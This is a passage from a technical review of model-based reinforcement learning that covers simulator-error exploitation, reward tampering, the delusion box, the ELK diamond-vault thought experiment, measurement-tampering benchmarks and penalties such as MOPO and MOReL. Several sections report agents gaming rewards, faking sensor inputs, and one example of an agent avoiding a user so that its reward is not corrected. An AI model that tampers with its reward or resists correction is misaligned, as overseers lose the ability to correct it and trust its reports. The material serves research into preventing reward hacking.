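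MOBILE lost more than 80 percent of its score on five of the nine datasets, but very little on two of the three Half-cheetah datasets. RAVL did well throughout, although the researchers readjusted one of its settings for the exact simulator.

Switching to the exact simulator also reduced MOBILE's penalty to zero, because an exact simulator has no uncertainty. The penalty had kept the agent away from states far from the recordings, including most edge-of-reach states. Sims and colleagues conclude that such penalties had been solving the edge-of-reach problem by accident. The harm came from losing the penalty, which was the only protection against a fault in the value function, rather than from the exact simulator itself.

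The result doesn't show that simulator errors are harmless in offline learning. Sims and colleagues note that learned simulators are very accurate on the standard benchmarks, and that both problems could occur together elsewhere. Later work treats the two problems as a tradeoff in choosing rollout length. According to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), short rollouts depend too heavily on biased value estimates, while long ones accumulate simulator errors. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) also distinguishes the overestimation from short rollouts from compounding error. Its method lets each rollout run for as long as the simulator seems reliable.

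### Failures that remain with perfect predictions

Two swap tests from 2026 used LeWM, a latent world model that plans towards a picture of the goal. In *IMWM*, Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) replaced LeWM's predictions with the true dynamics and kept the search and cost function the same. Success rose from 66.2 to 76.8 percent on a cube-moving task, but fell slightly, from 87.7 to 85.5 percent, on Two-Room, where an agent has to go through a doorway.

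Gao and colleagues then examined the candidate plans in the failed episodes. In 86 of the 87 failures on Two-Room, and 127 of the 139 on the cube task, none of the final candidates would have reached the goal, at either of the two points where the agent planned. They concluded that the search was at fault, because a planner can't choose a plan it never considers, even if its predictions are perfect. They returned to the learned model and gave the search better guidance, partly by starting from action sequences that people or other controllers had used in similar situations. Success rose to 99.2 percent on Two-Room and 94.7 percent on the cube task, well above what the exact simulator had achieved with the ordinary search.

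*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports a different fault in the same model on the same task. LeWM's cost is the squared straight-line distance to the goal's latent state. In one example from Two-Room, this cost ranked positions accurately within 12 pixels of the goal. Over the whole map, its rank correlation with the length of the real route was −0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match. Some regions far from the goal had a misleadingly low cost, and the agent got stuck in them.

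You et al. replaced this cost with one that adds up many short distances between similar recorded states instead of measuring in a straight line. When the goal was 75 steps away, success on Two-Room rose from 27 to 94.6 percent. The new cost also beat the old one when both planners ran every candidate in the exact simulator, so it was not just compensating for the model's errors. Giving the planner with the old cost four times as many candidates did not close the gap.

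The two explanations are compatible. If a misleading cost draws the cross-entropy method's candidates to the wrong region, the final round contains no plan that reaches the goal, so the search appears to be at fault. Gao and colleagues limit their conclusion to the original cost and search budget.

Swapping in an exact simulator may also start to make a difference once an engineer has fixed another problem. With the new cost function, You and colleagues attribute the remaining failures at the most distant Two-Room goals to the learned model's predictions. So if the swap makes no difference at first, it is worth repeating after each fix.

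### What a swap can attribute to model error

If the agent's real score rises with an exact simulator, and the simulator hasn't revealed anything that the agent couldn't observe, then the learned simulator's errors were lowering the score. The size of the rise applies only to that agent and that amount of search. A policy prior can keep a search away from large errors that a different planner using the same model might reach.

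An engineer can test whether the planner is exploiting the learned simulator's errors by repeating the swap at several levels of search. If the real score falls with more search in the learned simulator but keeps rising in the exact one, the planner is likely exploiting the errors. If it falls in both, the value function or the cost is probably at least partly at fault. If the agent does worse with the exact simulator, the engineer should look for other parts of the agent that changed with the simulator, such as a penalty that dropped to zero.

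None of these experiments tests a misspecified reward directly. The MuZero and offline-learning researchers judged agents by the same reward the agents were trying to maximize, such as winning at Go or scoring points in Atari, so they could not have detected a specification gap. You et al. come closest, because LeWM's cost was a poor guide to progress. But that cost is still lowest at the goal, whereas a misspecified reward can be highest for behaviour that nobody wanted.

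A direct test would run the agent with each combination of a sound or faulty reward and a learned or exact simulator, and score all four versions on the intended goal. With a faulty reward, the agent could easily do worse when it plans in the exact simulator. For example, the warehouse robot earns 20 every time a crate crosses the dock line. A simulator trained on logs in which each crate crosses only once might predict no reward for a second crossing, so a robot planning with it would go round the outside, deliver the crate and stop, for a return of 8. With an exact simulator, the robot would discover that it can move the crate back and forth across the line, which returns 188 but scores −12 on the intended goal. If we measured only the written reward, switching to the exact simulator would look like an improvement of 180 points.

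## Decide where the reward is computed

In the last example, the robot with the learned simulator stopped after one delivery because the network that predicted its reward had no second crossing of the dock line in its training data. If the engineer had instead run the reward code on the simulator's predicted positions, the robot would probably have stepped back and forth over the line. Two agents with the same task and equally good predictions can therefore exploit different errors, depending on where their rewards are computed.

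### Four sources of reward

Suppose the engineer wants to reward the robot for every crate that reaches the dock. There are four common ways to do it:

- *Code on true states.* The simulator is exact, and a short program checks where each crate is.
- *Code on predicted states.* The same program checks the positions that a learned simulator predicts.
- *A learned reward signal.* A scanner at the real dock sends +20 whenever it reads a new crate's label, and a network learns to predict what the scanner will send. MuZero also learns to predict its rewards.
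- *A classifier on predicted images.* A learned simulator predicts what the dock camera will show, and another network judges whether the picture shows a delivered crate.

| Source of the reward | Reward errors a planner can exploit | Can a simulated plan gain by altering a sensor? |
|---|---|---|
| Code on true states | Whatever the code leaves out | Rarely, because most exact simulators contain no sensor |
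| Code on predicted states | Whatever the code leaves out, and wrong scores for impossible states | Only if the code uses predicted sensor readings |
| Learned reward signal | Faults in the real signal, and errors in predicting it | Yes, if the network predicts the effect on the signal |
| Classifier on predicted images | Images that fool the classifier, and anything the camera doesn't show | Yes, if the predicted images show the effect |

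Every design with a learned simulator also lets the planner exploit false transitions, like the route through the rack.

The engineer can't always choose freely. Code can compute a reward only from a state it can read, such as a Go board or a list of crate positions. A latent state has no labels for code to read, which is one reason to use a learned signal or a classifier.

### States that never occur in the real environment

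*Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) showed that running correct reward code on states predicted by a learned simulator can fail badly, even though the code has no training errors of its own.

The experiments used the spaceship game Shooter. The player loses 1 point for each shot and earns 20 for a bullseye or 10 for any other hit. An explosion on the screen shows how many points the player has won, so a program can calculate the reward by looking for explosions. In one version, the learned simulator predicted each pixel from a patch of the previous image that was too small to show everything that mattered. It therefore drew misshapen explosions, which the program didn't recognize and gave no points for. As a result, a shot that would have hit a bullseye in the real game seemed only to lose 1 point.

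The program was correct on every screen the real game can produce. But a misshapen explosion never appears in the real game, so neither the rules nor any amount of recorded play can determine its reward. Talvitie argues that the best reward for planning is 20, because in this simulator the image follows a bullseye.

In Shooter, the mistake made good plans look bad, which a planner can't exploit. A mistake could just as easily make bad plans look good. Suppose the warehouse code gives a reward of 20 for each crate on the dock, and the simulator sometimes predicts that a crate dropped at the edge will turn into two. The code then gives 40 for a single crate, and the planner learns to drop crates at the edge.

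Talvitie's solution is to fit the reward to the simulator's mistakes. Run the same actions in the real environment and in the simulator, and call the states at step *t* *s*ₜ and *z*ₜ. The *hallucinated reward error* is the expected value of

Σₜ γ^(*t*−1) |*R*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *R̂*(*z*ₜ, *a*ₜ)|,

where *R* is the real reward and *R̂* is the reward that the planner uses in the simulator. Suppose a shot hits a bullseye two steps after the ship fires, and γ = 0.9. If the program gives 0 for the misshapen explosion, the error is 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. If a reward network gives 20, the error is zero, even though the image is still wrong.

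Talvitie proves that this quantity bounds the simulator's error in estimating the value of the policy that chose the actions. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the policy ignores the current state, as a policy of random actions does. The usual bound treats every wrongly predicted state as an error the size of the largest possible reward, so it is never tighter and can be much looser.

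To reduce the error, Talvitie trains a reward network on simulated states, each paired with the reward that the real game gave at the same step. In the experiments, the planner estimated each action's value from 50 random rollouts of 20 steps. With the small patches, the planner failed when it used the correct reward program, even after Talvitie had trained the simulator to keep long rollouts stable. It also did poorly with a reward network trained only on real screens. With paired training, it did about as well as with a perfect simulator. Paired training also gave the best results in the version with moving bullseyes.

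These were all versions of one small game, and the random rollouts didn't search for overrated states as a trajectory optimizer would. The method also requires running the real environment alongside the simulator, which is easy in a game but expensive with a robot. If a simulator produces the same false image after both a hit and a miss, no reward for that image can be right in both cases.

### Imagined values

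A simulated state that can't occur can mislead an agent even if the reward computed for it is right. Dyna is a form of background planning in which an agent updates its value function from simulated steps as well as real ones. Aminmansour, Jafferjee and colleagues (2020) argue in *Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* that Dyna goes wrong when an update moves the value of a real state towards the value of a simulated one. If the simulated state can't occur, real experience never directly corrects its value.

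One experiment used Borderworld, a grid with a reward of 1 at the goal and a border that the agent can't enter. The agent's simulator was perfect except that it allowed steps into the border, and every value started at 1. Simulated steps into the border then raised the values of the squares beside it. Three versions of Dyna that updated real squares towards simulated ones improved slightly and then stalled, because the agent kept walking towards the border. Two versions that avoided such updates earned far more reward over 250,000 steps.

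In Borderworld, the simulator correctly predicted no reward for entering the border, so the overestimate came from the value function. The agent used the border's values only because the simulator predicted an impossible step. The edge-of-reach problem is similar, but it comes from cutting rollouts short, so it can occur even with perfect transitions.

As a remedy, Aminmansour and colleagues propose running the simulator backwards. A *predecessor model* starts from a real state and predicts which state might have come before it. The algorithm then updates the value of the imagined earlier state towards that of the real one, so a false prediction mostly affects the value of a state that the agent will never visit. On the benchmark tasks Catcher and Puddleworld, with learned models, this method beat the versions that updated towards the values of simulated states, which did worse than an agent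 with no simulator. On Cartpole, most versions of Dyna helped.

The correct prediction for a backward model is harder to define because it depends on the policy. If two squares lead to the same place, the model will assign a higher probability to whichever one the agent used more often. Further training only partly helps an ordinary forward model, because the agent will collect data that can correct the model when it pursues a falsely high value, but not when it avoids a falsely low one.

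### When better predictions make tampering attractive

More accurate predictions would solve both of these problems, but they can make matters worse when an agent can interfere with its own reward.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) divides such interference into two types. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the program that calculates its reward. In *input tampering*, it changes the information the program receives. For example, a self-driving car might exploit a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. The CoastRunners boat did neither, because the game counted its hits correctly.

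*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that the theory of reinforcement learning puts the reward mechanism outside the agent's environment. Most rule-based simulators are built the same way. The rules of Go include no scoreboard that a player could alter, and a warehouse simulator that reads crate positions directly has no scanner to fool. Some versions of Super Mario are an exception. Everitt and colleagues mention a bug in them that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, and an exact simulator would reproduce that bug.

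A network that learns to predict the scanner's signal has no such protection. Suppose the robot can peel the labels off ten crates and show them to the scanner one at a time in 22 moves. The scanner sends 10 × 20 = 200, for a return of 178, although no crate has reached the dock. The table compares a crude simulator, which predicts that the robot can drive through a rack, with one that predicts everything correctly, including the scanner's response to loose labels. The table assumes that a robot that hits the rack gets stuck and wastes 20 moves.

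| | Crude simulator | Accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen plan | Drive through the rack | Show the scanner loose labels |
| Return in the simulator | 16 | 178 |
| Real return, same reward | −20 | 178 |
| Real score on the intended goal | −20 | −22 |
| Model gap | 36 | 0 |
| Specification gap | 0 | 200 |

Neither the robot that plans in the crude simulator nor the one that plans in the more accurate simulator delivers anything, but comparing simulated and real returns would reveal only the first failure. The second robot's simulated returns match its real ones because the flaw it exploits is in the reward itself, not in the simulator's predictions.

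Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, make a more general version of this argument with an imaginary device called the *delusion box*, which lets an agent change its observations before it receives them. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 1, the agent thinks the box exists with probability *p*, and it expects an average reward of *r* without using it. Using the box is worth at least *p*. Not using it is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), since the agent can't earn more than 1 even if there is no box. An agent that maximizes its reward signal will therefore use the box at the latest when

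*p* > 1/(2 − *r*).

For *r* = 0.5, this is about 0.67, and for *r* = 0.9 it is about 0.91. Ring and Orseau argue that an agent whose goal is defined by its observations would also use the box, and so would an agent that tries to make its observations predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge would not keep using it, because it would learn nothing about the world from faked observations.

### The diamond vault

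*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes the same danger for a classifier applied to predicted images. In its thought experiment, an AI controls a vault that protects a diamond. One network predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. Another network, trained on human judgments, rates how good the predicted video looks. The AI searches for the actions whose predicted video gets the highest rating.

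Some action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might let a thief take the diamond but leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would then be accurate, and a person watching it would say the diamond looks safe. More cameras would make the trick harder, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that they would stop a sufficiently capable planner.

### Whether a planner would find the trick

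A planner can choose to tamper only if its simulator predicts the benefit. Ring and Orseau assume an ideal agent that has already explored enough to be confident that the box exists. If a simulator is trained on ordinary deliveries, its data might not include a loose label. If it predicts no reward for one but is accurate about racks and aisles, the robot will take the aisle and earn 11 on average. Better predictions therefore widen the specification gap when they cover the tampering and tampering earns more reward than the task, but not in general.

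The planner's search also has to find the trick. A search guided by a policy prior from human drivers would rarely try peeling off labels, and a search only a few moves deep would stop before reaching the reward.

But missing data gives little protection to an agent that keeps exploring. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) added false rewards to three simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm received a bonus of 50 if it stayed in a small hidden region for 15 consecutive frames. Random movement was unlikely to trigger the bonuses, but ordinary reinforcement learning agents still learned to pursue them.

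Agents tamper readily when it takes only one action. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), all 80 agents that had a tampering action used it. In one set-up, all 20 agents without that action solved the task, but only 1 of the 20 with it did. In another, the number fell from 20 to none. Yet the optimal policy in one of the paper's calculations tampered only once or twice and still reached the goal in 12 or 13 steps. This suggests the agents got stuck tampering while learning, and that giving up on the task didn't necessarily earn more reward.

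*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) reports a similar collapse in a maze with a locked door. Adding a free reset action cut successful training runs from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. Agents typically used the reset more than 45 times per episode, although the paper notes that long, failed episodes leave plenty of time to do so. Both experiments made the shortcut easy to reach, so they don't show how often a planner would discover one through a learned simulator. A direct test would be to improve a simulator in stages and measure the model gap and the specification gap at each stage.

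### Basing the reward on the state of the world

*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes calculating reward from the agent's learned model of the world instead of from its observations. If the warehouse robot plans to show loose labels to the scanner, an accurate model predicts both a signal of +20 and a crate still on its shelf. A reward based on the crate's predicted position gives the robot nothing for this plan. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) compares an agent with this kind of reward to a dog owner who cares about the dogs themselves and so avoids delusions that would hide how they are doing.

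*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) argues formally that an agent whose reward depends only on the world's inner state has no incentive to deceive itself, while an agent that maximizes its reward signal does best by fixing the signal at 1. The paper also warns that agents that learn what to value from their rewards can manipulate the evidence so that they learn an easier goal.

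Hibbard's proposal needs an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* replies that an inaccurate model would cause simpler and more serious failures anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer. But the difficulty remains when a planner exploits its model's errors. Basing the reward on predicted states reduces the planner's incentive to tamper, but gives it more to gain from false predictions about the world. It also brings back Talvitie's problem of how to score states that can't occur.

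Everitt and colleagues examine when computing reward from the model's internal state prevents input tampering. The observations must sometimes reveal real progress on the task, or training will not push the model to represent it. The reward function must also interpret the internal state correctly, and further training can change what that state means. The model might represent 90 percent confidence that a crate is on the dock as (0.9, 0.1) before further training and as (0.1, 0.9) afterward. A reward function written for the old representation would then reward the opposite outcome.

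One proposal for preventing tampering with the reward function itself is to have an agent score its simulated futures with the reward function it has now. The agent then gains nothing directly from changing the function later. But an agent that considers how a new reward function would change its later behaviour may resist correction. In one example, an agent is supposed to collect diamonds but starts with a reward for rocks. If it considers this effect when it plans, it avoids the user who would correct the mistake and keeps collecting rocks. If it ignores the effect, it doesn't avoid the user, so it receives the correction and collects diamonds.

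### Finding the goal among learned numbers

The hardest part is finding what represents the crate or the diamond in a network's internal state. Christiano and colleagues argue that to predict a faked video correctly, a network must somehow represent the tampering. They consider training an additional output, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People would train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer.

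Two different reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* would answer from the network's representation of what happened, while a *human simulator* would work out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people can tell what happened, so both fit the training data equally well unless the labelers make mistakes, in which case the human simulator fits better. If a video was faked well enough to fool people, the human simulator would report that the diamond is safe.

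The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to favour reporters whose answers vary more with the network's internal state, because a human simulator gives the same answer for a real diamond and a convincing fake. But a reporter could pass this test by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among explanations that fit the video.

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built a practical test based on the vault in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They generated short programs in which a "robber" may remove a diamond from a list, and three measurements check whether it is still there. Some programs remove the diamond but alter the list so that it still prints "Diamond". A language model trained on such programs predicted individual measurements with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model can therefore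 learn to predict the results of tampering accurately if its training data include them.

The researchers then tried to separate real successes from faked ones, using reliable labels only for simple cases. Several methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but none matched a classifier trained with the true answers. On stories in which an AI may deceive an auditor about its profits, that classifier was almost perfect and no other method came close. The next best method on the stories looked for signs similar to those that appear when the measurements disagree, which suggests that an engineer should keep several independent measurements. However, the researchers wrote or generated the tampering themselves, and no planner searched for tricks that would escape detection.

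*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) has the same problem, although it defines an agent's reward by the actual condition of the person it cares for rather than by reports. Its proofs apply to a small, finite world where that condition is already part of the state. The paper leaves open whether a large model would form a description of that condition from language or other raw observations.

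### Screening what the agent learns

Opryshko and colleagues tested a way to stop an agent from learning to value tampering with its reward. When the agent receives an unexpected reward, their method briefly trains two copies of it, one with the new experience and one without. It then runs both copies in a simulator and scores them with the reward and value functions the agent has already learned. If the copy with the new experience scores lower, the agent discards the experience. In four grid worlds and three robot tasks, these agents did about as well as agents trained on the true reward.

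A simpler alternative is to train the reward network on clean data and then freeze it, so that tampered signals can't influence it. This worked as well as the true reward in five of the seven tasks, but failed where the network contained errors, because freezing it doesn't stop the agent from exploiting them. In one run, the agent's predicted return rose far above anything it could have earned, while its true performance collapsed.

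Screening needs examples that are free of hacking, so that the agent first learns the right objective. Without such examples, it worked no better than ordinary training. It would not have stopped the CoastRunners boat from circling, because a reward network that had already learned to give the targets a high reward would give circling a high reward too. Screening made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower.

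In the grid world closest to the delusion box, an agent waters tomatoes, and stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. The method prevented hacking only when the simulator tracked the real tomatoes instead of what the agent saw, and the researchers supplied that simulator. They tested a learned simulator in only one grid world, where the agent moves a box and a faulty tile gives extra reward. The method worked there, but nothing distorted the agent's view.

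## Limit the planner and correct the model

When a learned simulator produces a large model gap, an engineer can limit how much the planner gains from the simulator's errors or correct the errors. It makes sense to try the limits first, because most need no new data from the real environment. None of the usual defences repairs a faulty reward, though some keep the agent away from behaviour that would exploit it. Collecting more data, however, can make that behaviour easier to find.

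### Plan fewer steps ahead

A simulator's errors build up over a plan, so the simplest defence is to look less far ahead. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a formula for how far is safe. It measures distance by the *effective horizon*, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 steps at a discount factor of 0.9 and 100 steps at 0.99. The formula needs two numbers:

- δ is the simulator's worst error. For one state and action, the error is half the sum of the absolute differences between the real and predicted probabilities of each next state. It lies between 0 and 1, and δ is its largest value over all states and actions.
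- ε is the largest value inversion (a reversed ranking of two policies) that the engineer will tolerate.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no inversion can exceed ε as long as the effective horizon is at most

*H*(ε, δ) = ½ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)].

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.001 raises it to about 33 steps, so a simulator that is ten times as accurate allows plans only three times as long. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon below √(ε/δ), which is 10 steps in the first case and 32 in the second. Under this rule, the largest possible inversion is δ times the square of the effective horizon, or 100δ at a discount factor of 0.9 and 10,000δ at 0.99.

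A small example shows why the limit can't be any looser. Suppose an agent earns 1 per step until a machine breaks, and nothing afterwards. At each step it presses one of two buttons, one harmless and one that breaks the machine 1 percent of the time. If the simulator confuses the buttons, δ is 0.01. At an effective horizon of 11, the harmless button returns 11 and the risky one returns 10, so the simulator ranks the wrong button higher by 1. At an effective horizon of 100, the returns are 100 and about 50, so the same error reverses a difference of about 50.

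Most simulators do better than this worst case. In the paper's three-state example, the formula allowed inversions of up to 8.79 and 8.52 in two models, but the largest actual inversions were 0.66 and 4.35. The formula can also be too strict to use. The warehouse robot's rewards run from −1 for an ordinary move to 19 for the move that delivers the crate, a range of 20. To rule out inversions larger than 3, the difference between the aisle and the outside route, the engineer must set ε to 3/20 = 0.15. With δ = 0.01, the safe horizon is then about 4.5 steps, but the aisle takes 6 moves. If the simulator lets the robot pass through even a single rack, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε = 1.15 steps. An engineer also rarely knows δ, because the worst error may be in a state nobody has recorded. The formula is therefore more useful for judging how the horizon should change with accuracy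 than for choosing an exact setting.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term *planner overfitting* for behaviour optimized to exploit errors in the planner's model. The name comes from statistics, where a very flexible curve fits the noise in a small sample as well as the trend. A planner that looks further ahead can choose among more plans, so it has more ways to fit the simulator's mistakes. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Jiang and colleagues showed in 2015 that, for this reason, a planner with little data should use a shorter horizon.

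The drawback is that a shorter horizon may leave out rewards the planner needs. A robot that looks three moves ahead from the shelf predicts a return of −3 for every route, so it must choose between them using its value function. Shortening the horizon can therefore reduce the model gap but increase the value gap. With an exact simulator, δ is zero and the formula sets no limit on the horizon, so by the formula a shorter one only saves computing time. It is also a poor defence against reward hacking. It can keep the planner from finding a loophole that takes many moves to reach, but stepping back and forth over the dock line takes only two.

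### Start short rollouts from real states

Background planning can use short rollouts without ignoring the later stages of a task. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, developed a method called model-based policy optimization, or MBPO, which repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real environment and record what happens.
2. Train the simulator on all the recordings.
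3. Pick recorded states at random and run the policy in the simulator for *k* steps from each one.
4. Train the policy and its value function on the simulated steps.

Because the rollouts start at every stage of real episodes, the agent can practise the end of a task without first simulating the beginning.

Janner and colleagues worked out how far the real return can fall below the simulated one. For full-length rollouts, the guarantee is too weak to be useful. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a simulator error of 0.01, the real return could be 198 lower, although no return can exceed 100. For rollouts of *k* steps, the guarantee depends on two quantities between 0 and 1. One is the policy change *d*, which measures how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data. The other is the simulator's error *m* in the states that the new policy visits. Rearranging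 the formula shows that one more step improves the guarantee as long as

γ^*k* × *d* > *m*.

If γ = 0.99, *d* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.09, the best length is 11 steps.

The first version of the guarantee assumed that the simulator's error rises by twice the policy change. No rollout is worth making under that assumption, because each step adds more error than it removes. The measured error also rose as the policy moved away from the data, but it rose more slowly when the simulator had trained on more data, which is why a learned simulator can be worth using.

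On Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, the best schedule started with one-step rollouts and lengthened them to 15 steps during training. Using one-step rollouts throughout kept much of the benefit. The learned simulator was accurate enough for 200-step rollouts, but policies trained on them did worse, and 500-step rollouts were too inaccurate for the agent to learn effectively. On Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO performed as well after 300,000 real steps as the same learning algorithm did after 3 million steps without a learned simulator.

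Janner and colleagues found little sign that policies exploited the learned simulator. On Hopper, a policy's simulated and real returns were closely correlated, and across their tasks the simulator tended to underestimate the real return. They credit the short rollouts, but their method, MBPO, also collects new data throughout training and uses several networks as its simulator, which probably helped too.

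Simulated steps usually make up most of the training data in MBPO. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts them at 5 to 20 times the number of real steps once the simulator has proved reliable. It says the real steps remain essential for limiting the simulator's bias. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed rollout length with one that depends on where the simulator seems trustworthy.

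An agent that considers only the rewards inside each short rollout becomes short-sighted. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the extreme case, in which the policy maximizes only its immediate reward. A value function prevents this by estimating later rewards, but short rollouts can leave some of its estimates uncorrected, which is the edge-of-reach problem. With an exact simulator, short rollouts have no prediction errors to avoid, but the edge-of-reach problem remains. Short rollouts also don't stop reward hacking. Once the CoastRunners boat has found the lagoon, the lagoon is among the recorded states, and new rollouts will start there.

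### Keep the plan close to the data

A planner can look far ahead more safely if its plans resemble the recordings. For their chemical reactor, Boney and colleagues penalized plans that a denoising autoencoder found unfamiliar. A policy prior has a similar effect on tree search. The engineer can also choose a trusted policy, such as one that copies human drivers, and penalize the new policy more the further it departs from the trusted one.

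A penalty of this kind can restrain reward hacking too. Laidlaw and colleagues' lower bound on true improvement falls as the agent's visits to states and actions move away from the base policy's, so maximizing the bound penalizes that movement. The penalty is larger when the written and true rewards are less correlated. Human drivers almost never step back and forth over the dock line, so a robot that did so would incur a heavy penalty even if its simulator were exact. But the bound holds only if visits and returns come from the real environment, so it doesn't cover errors in a learned simulator. And if the base policy already exploits the reward, staying close to it preserves the exploit.

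The penalty also discourages good new behaviour. If the human drivers always took the outside route, the robot might never learn to use the aisle.

### Penalize uncertainty

The engineer can instead penalize only the steps that the simulator is likely to mispredict. Most methods estimate which steps these are with an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately to make the same predictions. In MBPO, each network starts from different random weights and trains on a different random sample of the recordings. The networks should learn much the same thing where there is plenty of data, but they often disagree where there is little. MBPO picks one network at random for each simulated step rather than penalizing disagreement, so an exploit that depends on a single network's mistake often fails, much as the Doom agent's exploits became less reliable at higher temperatures.

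Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, added a penalty to MBPO for offline learning, where the agent can't collect new data to correct the simulator. The agent maximizes the penalized reward

*r̃*(*s*,*a*) = *r̂*(*s*,*a*) − λ*u*(*s*,*a*),

where *r̂* is the predicted reward, *u* is the estimated uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. Each network predicts a range of outcomes instead of a single one, and *u* is the widest range that any of them predicts. Suppose the route through the rack has a predicted return of 16, *u* is 0.5 for the move into the rack and close to zero elsewhere, and λ is 20. The penalty lowers the return to 6, so the robot takes the aisle, which returns 11.

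If *u* were never smaller than the simulator's true error, and λ were large enough to cover the most return that such an error could cost, the penalized return would never exceed the real one. Yu and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the learned policy's real return is at least

real return of π − 2 × total expected penalty on π

for every policy π. If some policy really earns 11 and has a total penalty of 1, the learned policy earns at least 9.

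These conditions are hard to meet. With rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, λ would have to be 99, and an error of 0.01 would then cancel almost the whole reward for a step. Yu and colleagues therefore treat λ as a setting to tune, and acknowledge that their estimate of *u* has no theoretical guarantee. The estimate also doesn't distinguish between what the model hasn't learned and what is random. A simulator might have learned exactly how often a forklift blocks the aisle and still predict a wide range of outcomes there. A total penalty of more than 3 would then send the robot round the outside, although the aisle is better on average.

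*MOReL* (2020) uses a cut-off instead of a gradual penalty. *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that it measures the average distance between the next states that each pair of networks predicts, and takes the largest of these distances, dist(*s*,*a*). The planner then uses these transitions:

- If dist(*s*,*a*) is at or below a threshold, the next state comes from the simulator as usual.
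- If dist(*s*,*a*) is above the threshold, the agent goes to a state called HALT, receives a negative reward and can never leave.

*Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that ends the rollout with a reward of zero. This would be risky in the warehouse, where each move has a reward of −1. A robot more than 20 moves from the dock can expect a negative return, so it would gain by ending the rollout in an unfamiliar state. To prevent this, HALT must give a lower return than any real outcome.

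Yu and colleagues point out that MOPO lets an agent take a few risky steps and return to familiar states, while MOReL ends the rollout at the first risky step. MOPO's gradual penalty also leaves the agent more freedom than a rule to imitate the data. They showed this by using recordings of simulated robots running forward to train the robots for different tasks. BRAC-v, one of the methods they compared, uses no simulator and penalizes departures from the policy that produced the data.

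| New task | Best recorded episode | BRAC-v | MBPO, no penalty | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah: jump while running | 1,809 | 871 | 2,971 | 4,017 |
| Ant: run at a 30-degree angle | 2,312 | 2,333 | 14 | 2,531 |

MOPO's average score was higher than that of MBPO, which uses no penalty, on 11 of 12 standard datasets, although scores often varied widely between runs. The exception was the Hopper dataset that mixes expert and mediocre play, where MOPO scored 23.7, MBPO scored 56.0, and simply imitating the data scored 111.9. On data from a mediocre policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, MOPO scored 17.8 and BRAC-v scored 81.3. Yu and colleagues suspect that such data contain too few different actions to train a good simulator. An engineer should therefore check whether imitating the data already works better before using a penalty.

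An ensemble can't detect an error that all its members share. Suppose three networks predict that a move will take the robot 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 metres through a rack. The variance of these predictions is only 0.01, but all three are wrong because the robot can't pass through the rack. Shared errors are likely if the recordings contain a systematic mistake, as in Tian and colleagues' door task, or if the networks all lack the same information or extend a pattern in the same wrong way. Adding more networks of the same kind would probably not help much in these cases.

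With an exact simulator, *u* is zero, and in Yu and colleagues' theory the method finds the optimal policy. In practice, removing the penalty can expose edge-of-reach errors in the value function. The penalty doesn't correct a badly written reward either. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that MOReL originally took the reward function as given. MOPO can also predict the reward, and a version of its theory covers errors in that prediction, but the simulator may predict with little uncertainty that a second crossing of the dock line earns 20. These methods stop such a hack only if it leads through unfamiliar states, and Yu and colleagues list reward design as a separate challenge.

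*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO's penalty to train policies for real robots from recorded data.

### Prepare for the worst model or the worst policy

Instead of subtracting a penalty, an engineer can have the agent plan for the least favourable simulator that is still plausible. In a *robust Markov decision process*, the agent chooses its policy π to solve

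max over π of min over *P* in 𝒫 of *V*(π, *P*),

where 𝒫 is a set of possible transition models and *V*(π, *P*) is the policy's return under one of them. Foffano (2022), in *REAL Reinforcement Learning*, used an ensemble as the set. One player chooses the robot's actions, and an adversary chooses which network predicts each next state, trying to make the return as low as possible.

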